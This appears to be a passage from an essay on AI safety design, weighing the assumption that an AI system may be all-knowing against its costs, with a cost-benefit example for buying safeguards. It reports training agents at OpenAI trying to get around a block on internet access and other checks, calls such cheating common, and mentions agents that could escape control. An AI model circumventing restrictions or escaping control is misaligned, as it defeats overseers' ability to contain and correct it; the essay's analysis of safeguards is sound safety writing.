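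Yudkowsky's rule is that a system searching for a way past a security measure is already faulty, whether or not it finds one. By this standard, OpenAI had a bug two months before the attack. On 8 May, when an agent in training couldn't reach some files it needed, it tried to get around the block on internet access. The attempt failed, so someone who judged safety by results might have concluded that the block worked.

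None of this implies that an all-knowing system is likely. A company can be right to pay for a precaution against something it doesn't expect to happen. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million, and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if the company's AI system turned out to be able to predict its staff perfectly. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of that is above

$1 million / $1 billion = 0.1%.

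A manager who thinks the probability is 1% should buy it, while being 99% confident of never needing it. Cryptographers reason similarly when they assume that an attacker knows everything about a code except its key. They assume this so that the code's security doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance, even though they don't believe most attackers know that much.

The design assumption also has drawbacks. A system limited to approved actions will be unable to take many useful ones, and a system that pauses whenever it gains an ability will pause often. OpenAI might have had to stop work many times if it had done so whenever an agent tried to get around a restriction, since its technical report describes this kind of cheating as common in training. It is also unclear how anyone could confirm that a system passes. Nobody can test a system by making it omnipotent, and KataGo's developers couldn't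 find all its weaknesses even in a board game.

The test is also little use for comparing barriers, because no barrier would stop an omnipotent system. By this test, a locked door is no better than an open one, but when a check blocked the agents in July, they often had to look for a way around it.

Treating the assumption as a forecast is a different mistake, and its harms are easier to overlook. A company convinced that its system foresees everything might not investigate an alert, because it would expect the system to have planned for the investigation too. It might spend its money on hiding its plans from the system and leave the shared server unrepaired. The opposite forecast can be just as harmful. A company convinced that no machine could ever emulate its engineer might decide that it was safe and keep running tens of thousands of agents that could escape its control without emulating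 anyone.
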